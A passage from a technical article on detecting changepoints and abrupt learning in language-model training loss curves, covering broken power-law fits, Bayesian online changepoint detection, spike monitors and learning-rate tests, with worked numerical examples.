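Noise also matters more when Δ is small. At a kink of δ nats per step, the expression above equals δΔ, while independent noise in the three readings gives it a standard deviation of √6 × σ. If δ is 0.00001 and σ is 0.012 nats, the kink measures 1.7 standard deviations with Δ = 5,000 and 0.17 with Δ = 500. In a segmented regression on all 10,000 steps spanned by the readings at Δ = 5,000, the same kink would measure about 60 standard deviations. The rule makes most sense when there are few checkpoints and the change is large.

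The rule also always returns a step, even if the curve has no changepoint. On a smooth power-law curve, the upward bend is sharpest at the very start, so the rule returns the earliest step it can evaluate, which is Δ steps after the first reading. Doubling Δ then doubles that distance. Repeating the analysis with several values of Δ is an easy way to catch this.

### Loss deceleration in eight language models

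The most thorough use of segments on aggregate loss is the study by Mircea and colleagues. They trained six language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps, with about half a million tokens per step, and added the published curves of OLMo 1B and 7B. On log-log axes, each curve fell steeply at first and then much more slowly. They call the change *loss deceleration* and describe it with a power law that has one break:

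L(t) − a = b·t^(−c₀) × (1 + (t/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

The loss falls with a log-log slope of −c₀ well before step d₁, where the last factor is close to 1, and with a slope of −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The parameter f₁ sets how gradual the change is, and b sets the height of the curve. The constant a is the irreducible loss, but the team fixed it at zero in the fits to make them more stable.

Three numbers summarise each fit: the step t_d where the two straight lines cross, the loss L_d at the crossing, and the later rate of improvement r_d = c₀ + c₁. They predict the loss at a later step T as

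L_d × (t_d/T)^(r_d).

| Model | Break loss L_d | Break step t_d | Later slope r_d | Predicted final loss | Actual final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.86 | 3.88 |
| 37M | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| 78M | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| 144M | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 285M | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| 472M | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
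| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

The first row is easy to check:

- t_d/T is 5,900/262,144, or 0.0225.
- 0.0225^0.013 is 0.952.
- 4.05 × 0.952 is 3.86 nats, against an actual loss of 3.88.

The same calculation for the 472M model gives 2.74 nats, slightly further from the printed 2.77 than rounding explains.

Loss fell much more slowly after the break. Doubling the number of steps cut the 14M model's loss by about 11% before the break and about 0.9% after it. For OLMo 7B, the reductions were about 18% and 3.6%. Larger models generally reached a lower loss by the break and improved faster after it, although the trend across rows is uneven. Most of the benefit of size had appeared by the break. The losses of the 14M and 472M models differed by 0.89 nats at the break and 1.08 nats at the end of training.

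### Whether the break is a real corner

A good fit with one break doesn't show that anything abrupt happened near step 5,000. The fitted values of f₁ suggest a fairly gradual change in the larger models. In this formula, the slope completes the middle 80% of its change while the step number grows by a factor of 81^(f₁).

| Model | f₁ | 10% of the slope change complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
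| 14M | 0.20 | Step 3,800 | Step 9,200 |
| 472M | 0.39 | Step 2,000 | Step 10,800 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.76 | Step 900 | Step 24,400 |

The corner in the OLMo 7B fit is the point where two extrapolated lines cross, at a loss of 2.64 nats. At the same step, the fitted curve is at 2.97 nats.

The fitted break also moves when only the later part of the curve changes. Mircea and colleagues repeated their runs with a cosine-decayed learning rate instead of a constant one. By step 5,000 the two schedules differed by less than 0.1%, so the early curves should have been almost the same. But the fitted break came 12% to 26% earlier in the six models, several times the reported uncertainty of 2% to 4%. A different slope late in training tilts the second fitted line, which moves the point where it crosses the first. The break step therefore depends partly on the whole run, and it would be a mistake to search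 the checkpoints around it for a single event.

Warm-up is another possible cause. All six models had a 2,000-step warm-up, and the team varied the batch size, sequence length, optimizer and decay but not the warm-up. The best clue is that raising the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens per step moved the 144M model's break only from step 5,120 to step 4,893, so it came after almost four times as much text. Something that depends on the number of updates, such as warm-up, fits this better than something that depends on the amount of text. The break also behaves differently from the onset of induction heads, which should come about 40% sooner in steps when the batch is four times larger, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. Changing the optimizer had a much larger effect than changing the batch size. Using Muon moved the break from step 5,650 to step 1,569.

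The third alternative is a smooth curve with an irreducible loss, which bends on log-log axes without any event. Because the published fits set a to zero, the break must account for all the bending. A rough test is to draw the smooth formula E + A·t^(−α) through three points of the fitted curve, at step 1,000, step 10,000 and the end. For the 14M model, this gives E = 3.85 and α = 0.96, and between those points the smooth curve differs from the broken one by up to 0.19 nats, well above the broken fit's typical error of about 0.05 nats. But the largest difference is at about step 2,000, where the warm-up ended. For OLMo 7B, E is 1.94, α is 0.47 and the largest difference is only 0.07 nats.

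An irreducible loss alone thus doesn't quite reproduce either curve, though it comes close for the large model, and a smooth curve fitted to every reading would come closer still. To decide between the two formulas, someone would have to fit both to the raw losses and penalize the broken one for its two extra parameters. The team also smoothed the losses before fitting, averaging each one with roughly the preceding sixth of the run. This delays the break by several hundred steps. It also correlates neighbouring values, so the reported uncertainties are probably too small.

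The slowdown is real, and the break is a compact way to compare models. The case for a sudden transition is reasonable for the smallest models and weak for OLMo 7B.

### Zero-sum learning

Mircea and colleagues explain the slowdown by conflict between tokens. After the break, an update that improves the predictions of some tokens makes others worse by nearly as much, which they call *zero-sum learning*. They measure it by comparing the change in each token's loss, Δℓ, between two checkpoints:

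D = 1 − |sum of all Δℓ| / (sum of all |Δℓ|)

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.6, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.4 nats. The changes add up to −0.2 and their sizes to 2.0, so D is 0.9. The average size of a change, M, is 0.5 nats, but the aggregate loss falls by only M × (1 − D) = 0.05 nats.

This identity divides the slowdown into two factors. As training passed the break, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make progress ten times slower, so most of the slowdown came from cancellation.

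Cancellation can occur without conflict, because D approaches 1 whenever the aggregate loss levels off while individual losses keep jittering. Gradients, which give the direction in which each token would push the weights, are more telling evidence. The team found that the gradients of different tokens opposed each other strongly from the start, and that the opposition peaked around the break. They mostly used approximate gradients because true per-token gradients take about 1,000 times as much computation, but a check with true gradients on the smaller models showed the same pattern. They also tested whether the optimizer was overshooting because the loss surface had become too sharply curved, and found that the surface instead became flatter around the break.

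Nobody has yet removed the conflict to see if the slowdown disappears. The closest test is a run with another optimizer, AdEMAMix. After the break, its slope was 0.050, compared with 0.043 for the standard optimizer, and it usually had less cancellation. This fits the explanation, but the optimizers also differ in other ways.

Even if zero-sum learning is the right explanation, it describes how updates interact and doesn't identify any new circuit. OLMo 1B checkpoints from after the break usually did better on downstream tests than OLMo 7B checkpoints with the same loss from before or during it, which is slight evidence that the models learn different things on either side of the break. But the 1B model had also trained on much more text by the time it reached that loss.

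### Conflicting dates from sparse checkpoints

Researchers often run the same methods on measurements taken at a few dozen checkpoints or fewer, and the results can depend heavily on which one they use. Two recent studies are examples, though neither analysed the aggregate loss.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model on about 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of English grammar. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. At every checkpoint, the team measured how much more predictable the grammatical sentences were to the model than the ungrammatical ones. They then dated the change in this gap with a CUSUM method and with the software library *ruptures*. For the category on causative verbs, CUSUM placed the change at step 30,000 and *ruptures* placed it at step 8,200, in a run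 whose last checkpoint was at step 30,800.

The CUSUM date is suspect because Manna and colleagues chose the split with the largest difference between the means before and after it, without the usual weighting for segment length. With 40 checkpoints and independent noise of standard deviation σ, that difference has a standard error of 0.32σ for a split in the middle and 0.73σ for a split that leaves two checkpoints at the end. Noise alone is therefore more likely to produce a large difference near the ends. The team excluded a few checkpoints at each end, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

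Across all 67 categories, the CUSUM dates range from step 350 to step 30,000, while the *ruptures* dates range only from 3,450 to 9,750. This difference affects the study's conclusions about nine categories in which the model first preferred the ungrammatical sentences and later the grammatical ones. Their average date is step 20,367 by CUSUM and 6,994 by *ruptures*, so only CUSUM places their change clearly later than in the other categories. The team preferred CUSUM because it separated the groups better, but a bias towards the ends of the run could also produce that separation.

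The two methods also detect different kinds of change. This CUSUM finds the largest difference in means, while the *ruptures* analysis uses binary segmentation to detect any change in distribution and reports the first one it finds. The listed warm-up of 32,000 steps is longer than the whole run. If that figure is correct, the learning rate was still rising at the last checkpoint, and there was no settled period to compare with.

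Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, ran PELT on an even shorter series, 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. The series tracked how abruptly information about grammar and meaning becomes readable from one layer of the network to the next. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a change at step 256, with the measure's average rising from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, though the measure swung between about 100 and 291 early on and stayed near zero from step 4,000.

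The change in the smaller model seems to depend on a single value. At step 1,000 the measure came close to 300, the maximum the method allows, and Rahbar considers this a likely artefact of the curve fitting. The ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards average about 66, but without step 1,000 the average is about 40, the same as before the supposed change.

The checkpoints are also unevenly spaced. Ten of the 19 come from the first 256 steps, and the last two are 79,000 steps apart. PELT gives each checkpoint equal weight, so the first 256 steps make up more than half of the series. PELT can still place a jump between two checkpoints, but a slope per checkpoint would cover far fewer steps at the start of the run than at the end. CPOP is better for kinks, with step numbers or their logarithms as the time axis.

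## Detecting a change while training is under way

Segment fitting needs a finished run, and by then most checkpoints from around a change may be gone. An alarm during training lets the team save extra checkpoints, although the detector has far fewer readings from after the change.

### Tracking the length of the current run

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of readings since the last changepoint. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The analyst sets the probability of a drop to zero, called the *hazard rate* H, in advance. With H = 1/1,000, the analyst expects a change every 1,000 readings on average.

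When a new reading x arrives, the method updates the probability P(r) of each run length r:

1. **Prediction.** For each r, use only the last r readings to predict x. Let π_r be the probability density that this prediction gave to the value that arrived.
2. **Growth.** Run length r + 1 gets the weight P(r) × π_r × (1 − H).
3. **Reset.** Run length 0 gets the weight H × (the sum of P(r) × π_r over all r).
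4. **Normalisation.** Divide every weight by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest prediction assumes Gaussian noise of known size around a constant but unknown level. Gundersen's explainer *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, which has the same title as the paper, uses this version as its worked example. Suppose the readings are residuals divided by their noise level σ, and the level of a new segment has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After r readings with sum S, the prediction is normal with mean S/(r + 1) and variance 1 + 1/(r + 1).

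In this example, H = 1/100. The detector has processed 50 residuals that average zero, and it assigns 99% probability to a run length of 50 and 1% to a run length of zero. The next three residuals are −2, −3 and −2. The first has a density of 0.056 under the long run's prediction and 0.104 under the new run's, so it is only slight evidence for the new run. The table shows the second update in full.

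| Run length before the reading | Probability | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Density at −3 | Probability × density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.972 | −0.04 | 1.02 | 0.0053 | 0.00520 |
| 1 | 0.018 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.0859 | 0.00157 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.0297 | 0.00030 |

The products add up to 0.00707, so the long run's new probability is 0.00520 × 0.99/0.00707, or about 73%. After the third reading, the most probable explanation is a change just before the first of the three.

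| Latest reading | No change | Change before reading 1 | Before reading 2 | Before reading 3 | Before reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99.0% | 1.0% | | | |
| −2 | 97.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | | |
| −3 | 72.8% | 22.0% | 4.2% | 1.0% | |
| −2 | 35.5% | 53.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The last entry in every row is 1%. With a constant hazard rate H, the probability of run length zero is always exactly H in this version of the algorithm, because the newest reading still counts towards the old run. An alarm that depends on run length zero becoming likely will therefore never go off. A workable rule uses the total probability of all short run lengths, for instance those below 500.

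The number of possible run lengths grows with every reading, so the full calculation takes about 100 billion updates over 450,000 steps. Adams and MacKay suggest *pruning*, or discarding the tail of the distribution when its total probability is below a threshold such as 10^−4. The average work per step then depends on the typical run length, not the length of the whole series.

Pruning is riskier for small changes, because the true time may look very unlikely at first. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) tests a common variant that keeps only the 50 most probable times. For kinks in series of 1,000 readings, the resulting distribution over the time of the change was off by 432 readings on average. The paper's method, which merges neighbouring times that imply similar behaviour after the change, was off by about one reading with the same limit.

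### Why a falling loss causes repeated alarms

The constant-level model suits one of Adams and MacKay's examples, measurements taken while drilling a well, where the signal stays nearly flat within each layer of rock. A training loss keeps falling, so a constant level soon describes it poorly, and the method starts a new segment even though the decline hasn't changed.

A short calculation gives the rate. If the loss falls by b nats per step, splitting n readings into two equal halves with separate levels reduces the scaled squared error by

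b²n³/(16σ²).

The split is favored when this exceeds 2 ln(1/H), which is 13.8 for H = 1/1,000. With noise of 0.012 nats and a decline of 0.02 nats per 100 steps, this takes only about 93 steps. In the power-law example used earlier for log-log axes, the loss falls by only 0.003 nats per 1,000 steps at step 100,000, but a split is still favored after about 1,500 steps. These alarms are correct in a sense, because the average loss has changed, but they would occur in any healthy run.

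One remedy is to monitor residuals from a fitted trend. In a live run, the analyst has to fit the trend to past data and extrapolate it, because a trend refitted at every step would partly follow the change. By the same formula, even a slope error of 0.0001 nats per 1,000 steps causes a false detection after about 15,000 steps, so the analyst has to refit the trend more often than that.

The other remedy is to fit a line in each segment. If a new segment's line is independent of the old one, the run-length method only needs a different prediction. A kink violates the method's assumption that data after a change don't depend on the old segment's parameters, because the new line has to start where the old one ended. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Bagel* by looking for at most one change at a time and restarting the detector after each alarm. They model a kink at step τ using the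 segmented regression of the previous section, with priors on its coefficients. The regression can include other known influences, so an analyst could add the learning rate as a term.

Yang and colleagues simulated series in which both the level and the slope of a line could change, and set the alarm thresholds so that 5% of series with no change produced an alarm. With 50 candidate times, merging had an average delay of 348 readings and pruning had one of 409, compared with 346 for the full calculation. Pruning missed the change or raised the alarm too early in 9% of runs, compared with 2% for merging.

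They also applied the method to a week of data from language models in use on Microsoft's Azure service, tracking the average number of tokens generated per coding request in five-minute intervals. The detector found three changes, with delays of 7, 278 and 20 intervals. The second took about 23 hours to detect because it was mainly a change in the daily pattern, which takes most of a day to become apparent. Nobody knows the true changepoints, so the example shows that the method can run on such data but not how accurate it is.

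### Choosing the hazard rate and handling spikes

The hazard rate H is hard to choose for a training run, since H = 1/1,000 implies about 450 changes in 450,000 steps. An analyst who expects five would set it to 1/90,000. H affects the detector only through its logarithm, so a tenfold error is tolerable.

Another option is to tune the alarm threshold on data without a change, as Yang and colleagues do. In their setup, the assumed probability that a change has occurred then doesn't affect the alarms, because the tuned threshold compensates for it, but the prior on the size of the change still matters.

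A constant hazard rate also assumes that changes are equally likely throughout training, but loss spikes are not. *K2-V2* reports that the vast majority occurred in the first 40% of its run, while spikes in the flagship *K2-Horizon* run persisted until late in training. The analyst can let H vary with the training step, but should have a reason for the pattern before looking at the curve.

Spikes are a more serious problem than a poor choice of H. With H = 1/1,000 and the prior from the worked example, a single residual beyond about 5.4σ makes a change more likely than not. Half of the spike episodes in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer, but the median episode peaked at about 17 times the typical fluctuation. After one such reading, the long run length has almost no probability left, and pruning may delete it permanently.

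Letting the method estimate the noise level doesn't help much with extreme readings. The prediction then follows a Student's t distribution, which allows for them, but after hundreds of readings in a run it is almost Gaussian. Capping the residuals is more effective. With a cap of 3σ, it takes three extreme readings in a row, rather than one or two, to make a change the leading explanation. Longer spikes need a separate rule that excludes them from the detector's input.

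### How long detection takes

Suppose the levels before and after a jump of Δ are both known. Each reading after the jump then adds an average of Δ²/(2σ²) to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the new level. Before the jump, the odds of a change at that particular step are about H to 1. The evidence has to make up for this, so the delay is approximately

ln(1/H) × 2σ²/Δ².

For H = 1/1,000 and a jump of 0.2σ, the formula gives a delay of 6.9 × 50, or about 345 steps. Individual delays vary a lot, because the accumulated evidence after 345 steps has a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 3.7. The formula also counts only the evidence for the exact step of the change. The detector adds up the probabilities of many neighbouring steps, so the total probability of some recent change reaches one half sooner.

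| Hazard rate | Approximate delay for a jump of 0.2σ |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 230 steps |
| 1/1,000 | 345 steps |
| 1/10,000 | 461 steps |
| 1/100,000 | 576 steps |

The offline test needed about 2,800 steps to detect a jump of the same relative size, 0.01 nats with σ = 0.05. Half of those steps came before the jump, so the 345 steps should be compared with 1,400. The offline test also had to estimate the old level from only 1,400 readings. If a long earlier run had already established that level, about 700 steps after the jump would be enough. Most of the remaining gap exists because the offline figure was for a 90% chance of detection, while the formula gives a rough average. For a 50% chance, the 700 steps fall to about 400.

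In practice, nobody knows the new level in advance. If the detector estimates it from a prior with a standard deviation of σ, the delay grows from 345 to about 500 steps. With a prior ten times wider, the delay is about 620 steps. Correlated noise has a larger effect. With an AR(1) coefficient of 0.5, the long-run variance replaces σ² in the formula, and the delay grows from 345 to about 1,040 steps.

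For a kink with known slopes, the gap between the old and new paths keeps growing, and the evidence accumulated after m steps is about δ²m³/(6σ²). With σ = 0.05, a slope change of δ = 0.00001 nats per step takes about 1,000 steps to detect. In the table of invented losses, the slope steepens by about 0.0012 nats per step at the induction-head bump, which the same formula puts at a delay of only about 40 steps. But the formula assumes that the earlier trend is known. In that example, the decline had slowed from almost 0.9 to 0.05 nats per 100 steps within the first 800 steps, so a live detector would have had no settled trend to compare with.

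The link between delay and false alarms is easiest to see in the online version of CUSUM. This detector keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a level h. For small jumps, standard approximations give

- average time to a false alarm ≈ (2σ²/Δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)
- average delay ≈ (2σ²/Δ²) × (h − 1 + e^(−h))

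The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with h, but the detection delay grows only linearly. The trade-off for a jump of 0.2σ is as follows.

| Average steps to a false alarm | False alarms in 450,000 steps without a change | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 110 steps |
| 10,000 | 45 | 220 steps |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 330 steps |
| 450,000 | 1 | 405 steps |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 110 steps. Yang and colleagues point out that a Bayesian detector that treats all change times as equally likely closely resembles the classic Shiryaev–Roberts method, which adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible change time. Without a change, this total grows by an average of one per step, so a detector that raises an alarm when the total reaches 10,000 will run for at least 10,000 steps, on average, before a false alarm.

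If an alarm only leads the team to save a checkpoint, 45 false alarms in a run may be acceptable. The detection delay still matters, because a checkpoint saved after the alarm contains only the changed network. To compare it with the network before the change, the team has to always keep a few recent checkpoints that go back further than the longest delay it expects.

### Spike monitors in real training runs

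The monitors that teams build for training runs are usually much simpler, and they look for instability. One is part of OLMo-core, the software that trains the OLMo models. According to *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*, it flags a spike when the loss is more than six standard deviations above the mean of the previous 128 values. It applies the same rule to the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, and reports the share of the last 10,000 steps that had a spike in either series.

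With Gaussian noise, this rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it is poorly suited to detecting small, lasting shifts. If the loss rises by σ and stays there, a reading must be 5σ above the new average to trigger an alarm, which happens about three times in ten million readings. After 128 steps, the window contains only readings from the new level, so it holds no evidence of the shift. The rule also doesn't respond to drops of any size, so it can't detect the kind of drop that accompanies the formation of induction heads.

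Spikes also stay in the window and can hide later ones. After a single spike of 15σ, the standard deviation over the 128 values rises to about 1.7σ, and for the next 128 steps a reading must be about 10σ above normal to count as a spike. A steep decline has a similar effect because the mean of the window lags behind the current loss. If the loss falls by 0.02 nats per 100 steps and the noise is 0.012 nats, the threshold is about 8σ above the current loss. The rolling median in *K2-Horizon* is less affected by individual spikes.

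Teams mostly want to know whether to intervene. *COPUS* describes how, after each of about 20 spikes, the team training Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. More recent systems let narrow spikes recover by themselves and roll back automatically only for wide ones. They again need a rule for how long a rise must last before they roll back, but these rises are far larger than the shifts a changepoint detector is designed to find.

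### Tests for lowering the learning rate

An older line of research used statistical tests on live runs to decide when to lower the learning rate. At a constant rate, training progresses quickly at first, then reaches a *stationary phase*, in which the weights only fluctuate and the loss stops improving until the rate is lowered.

The most direct test uses the loss itself. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2020) describes the SLOPE test, which fits a straight line to the last N batch losses. The learning rate stays the same if a t-test shows with high confidence that the line slopes downwards. Otherwise it falls by a constant factor, such as ten.

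The test worked badly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the first cut came after a few epochs, but after that the test triggered another cut almost every time it was run, and the learning rate soon became too small to reach a good final loss. This probably happened because the rate was cut whenever the test failed to detect progress, even if the loss was still falling. With noise of 0.012 nats, the slope over 1,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.0013 nats per 1,000 steps. If the loss is falling by 0.003 nats per 1,000 steps, a test at the 5% level misses the decline about a quarter of the time. Each miss cuts the rate, which slows the decline and makes the next miss more likely.

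Zhang and colleagues had more success with a test on the weights. Let w be the list of weights, d the direction of the update and α the learning rate, so that each step replaces w by w − αd. The squared length of w changes by

−2α⟨w, d⟩ + α²‖d‖²,

where ⟨w, d⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the stationary phase this change has to average zero, so ⟨w, d⟩ − (α/2)‖d‖² must average zero as well. Their method, SASA+, computes this quantity at every step and lowers the learning rate when a 95% confidence interval for its mean includes zero. Because neighbouring values are strongly correlated, they estimate the variance from the averages of longer blocks.

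SASA+ matched hand-tuned schedules on both image datasets. On a small language model, it kept improving the training loss while the validation loss got worse, so the team had to add a rule based on validation loss. The SLOPE test was still useful earlier in training, while their software was gradually raising the learning rate. It reliably detected when the loss had stopped falling, which kept the rate from growing too large.

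Other tests compare successive gradients, which tend to point the same way early in training and tend to oppose each other slightly in the stationary phase. Chee and Toulis (2018), in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*, add up the inner products of successive gradients and halve the learning rate when the total turns negative.

This approach has a weakness because the signal can be tiny. Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020) prove in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the test cannot time learning-rate cuts well, even on a simple bowl-shaped loss. In the stationary phase, the average inner product is proportional to the learning rate, but the noise in each inner product is not. At a learning rate of 0.01, averaging out the noise takes on the order of 10,000 steps, although the stationary phase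 may begin after about 100. Pesme and colleagues propose a test based on distances instead.

All these tests check whether progress has stalled, not whether the network has changed what it computes. Anyone analysing the log of a run that uses them also has to add every learning-rate cut to the list of planned events, even though nobody planned when it would happen.

### Bayesian detection on a network's own loss

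No published study appears to apply Adams and MacKay's Bayesian online changepoint detection to the pretraining loss of a language model, though the method is reasonable to try. The closest example comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and must detect when the task changes. Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, ran the method on a network's prediction scores, averaged over each batch. They used a hazard rate of 1/500 and raised an alarm when the probability of a change passed a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6.

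Each method's score was the number of correct detections, those within five steps of a real change, divided by the number of distinct changes that were either real or reported. In one problem, the network distinguished a new pair of handwritten digits in each task. The Bayesian method scored between 0.38 and 0.71 with 10 images per batch, depending on the cut-off, and at least 0.95 with 100. In the hardest problem, only one of five image classes changed at a time, and the scores rose from at most 0.07 to between 0.86 and 0.96 with the same increase in batch size.

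Larger batches helped a great deal, which is encouraging for language models, whose batches contain millions of tokens. But most changes of interest in pretraining are much gentler than the abrupt rise in loss caused by a new task. Even with these abrupt rises, which are easier to detect, the team had to make the detector wait 100 steps after each alarm, because otherwise it often reported further false changes near the first.

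Titsias and colleagues got better results with another method, which uses a saved checkpoint to score all the batches that arrive over the next 100 steps. The checkpoint doesn't learn, so its loss has no downward trend, and an ordinary likelihood-ratio test for a jump is enough. To limit false alarms over many tests, they gave test number i, counting from zero, a false-alarm probability of

0.01 × 0.99^i × δ.

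These probabilities add up to less than δ, the limit for the whole stretch between two real changes. With a test every 50 steps, a pretraining run of 450,000 steps would include 9,000 tests, and by the end the probability allowed per test would be so small that no realistic change could be detected. For such a long run, dividing δ evenly among the tests would be better.

A frozen earlier checkpoint could also help separate changes in the data from changes in the network. If the live network's loss shifts and the checkpoint's loss on the same batches shifts by a similar amount, the text has probably become harder or easier. If the checkpoint's loss stays level, the cause is more likely in the network or the optimizer. The checkpoint has to process the same batches as the live network, but even running it on a sample of each batch would remove much of the noise from the comparison, as a fixed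 validation set does.

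## How averaging over tokens hides abrupt learning

Every method so far can detect a change in the aggregate loss only if it stands out from the noise. Abrupt learning often produces no such change. A new skill usually lowers the loss on only a small share of tokens, and a network learns different skills at different times, so the average can keep falling smoothly.

### Changes that affect few tokens

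If a change lowers the loss by d nats on a share p of the tokens and doesn't affect the loss on the rest, the aggregate loss falls by p × d. Suppose a model learns to close brackets correctly, which affects 0.1% of tokens. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from 8% to 61%. The aggregate loss falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats.

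With the same illustrative noise of 0.05 nats and the same threshold of 2 ln n, the detection formula for a single jump shows that a 90% chance of detection requires about 92,000 steps. The table gives the results for other shares and for the noise of the *K2-Horizon* run.

| Share of tokens | Drop on those tokens, in nats | Drop in the aggregate, in nats | Steps needed, noise 0.05 | Steps needed, noise 0.012 |
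|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 2,800 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 | 92,000 | 4,150 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.0002 | 12 million | 600,000 |

Even with the lower noise, detecting a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would take more steps than the whole *K2-Horizon* run.

These figures also hold only if the trend is flat, and no training loss stays flat for 92,000 steps. Between steps 54,000 and 146,000, the power-law curve used earlier for log-log axes falls by about 0.31 nats, and its slope shrinks to just over a quarter of its starting value. A 1% error in the fitted decline would be larger than the 0.002-nat jump.

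The same change is easy to see in the mean loss of the tokens that depend on the new skill, but the analyst has to know which tokens those are. In a batch of 262,144 tokens, there are about 262 of them. If their losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, their mean has a standard error of 0.12 nats, so a 2-nat drop stands out in a single batch.

### Many abrupt drops in one smooth curve

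Small changes could still add up to a visible drop if they happened at the same time. Suppose 10% of tokens each improve by 2 nats within 100 steps. If they all improve during the same 100 steps, the aggregate loss drops by 0.2 nats over those steps. If their drops are spread evenly over 10,000 steps, the aggregate loss falls in a straight line, by only 0.002 nats per 100 steps.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain why loss curves follow power laws. They proposed that a network learns discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The power law then follows in three steps:

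1. Let the k-th most common skill matter for a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and let the time to learn it be inversely proportional to that share.
2. After t steps, the network has learned the first n skills, where n grows like t^(1/(α+1)).
3. The skills it still lacks contribute a loss proportional to n^−α, which is t^(−α/(α+1)).

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each example consists of 100 random bits and a code for one subtask. The subtask determines which three bits matter, and the network has to predict whether those three contain an odd number of ones. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so learning the most common subtask lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats and learning the hundredth lowers it by 0.0004. The loss on each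 subtask plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average over all subtasks followed a smooth power law.

Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They had only one run per size, and they warn that the sharp drops could be noise.

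### When the sum stays convex

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for real loss curves. They describe the loss on one token at step t with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(t) = (final level) + d / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ)))

Here d is the size of the token's drop, and τ is its *learning time*, the step at the centre of the drop. λ sets how abrupt the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop takes 4.4/λ steps, or about 220 steps when λ = 0.02.

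The rate at which this loss falls is a *pulse*, a single hump centred on τ. It has a height of dλ/4 and an area of d. The aggregate loss is the mean of all the token losses, so its rate of descent R(t) is the mean of all the pulses. If every pulse has roughly the same shape g, only the learning times matter:

R(t) = the sum over τ of s(τ) × g(t − τ),

where s(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ. Mathematicians call this sum a convolution. In effect, it blurs the distribution of learning times by the width of one pulse. When s(τ) changes little over that width, R(t) is simply s(t) times the average drop. A distribution proportional to t^−(1+α) therefore gives the familiar power law, in which the loss above its floor shrinks like t^−α.

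The formula also implies a condition for bumps. A loss curve is convex wherever its rate of descent, R, is falling. R at step t is a weighted average of s over nearby steps, so if s falls throughout those steps, R falls too and the curve stays convex, however abrupt each token's drop is. (The very start of training is an exception, because the first pulses need time to build up.) A bump requires R to rise, which happens only if more tokens reach their learning time per step than shortly before. If pulses differ, a bump could also come from tokens whose drops are unusually large or abrupt.

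The number of tokens needed depends on how strongly the curve already bends. If a share p of the tokens has the same learning time, their combined pulse raises R by at most about 0.096·p·d·λ² per step, while a power-law background lowers it by α(1 + α)(L − E)/t² per step. The table compares these two rates for the earlier power-law curve (E = 2, α = 0.3) and a group whose drop takes 500 steps.

| Step | Drop in the aggregate needed for a bump, in nats | Share of tokens, if each improves by 2 nats |
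|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0003% |

Early in training, only a very widely useful skill can produce a bump in the aggregate loss curve. Induction heads are a plausible example, since they lowered the aggregate loss by roughly 0.25 nats. Later, the background is nearly straight, so a small group of tokens can make the underlying curve non-convex, but noise hides the change. With noise of 0.012 nats, detecting a jump of 0.001 nats takes about 19,000 steps.

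### Evidence from language models and arithmetic

Wang and colleagues tested the decomposition in more than 110 training runs, using models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text.

| What varied | Runs | Range |
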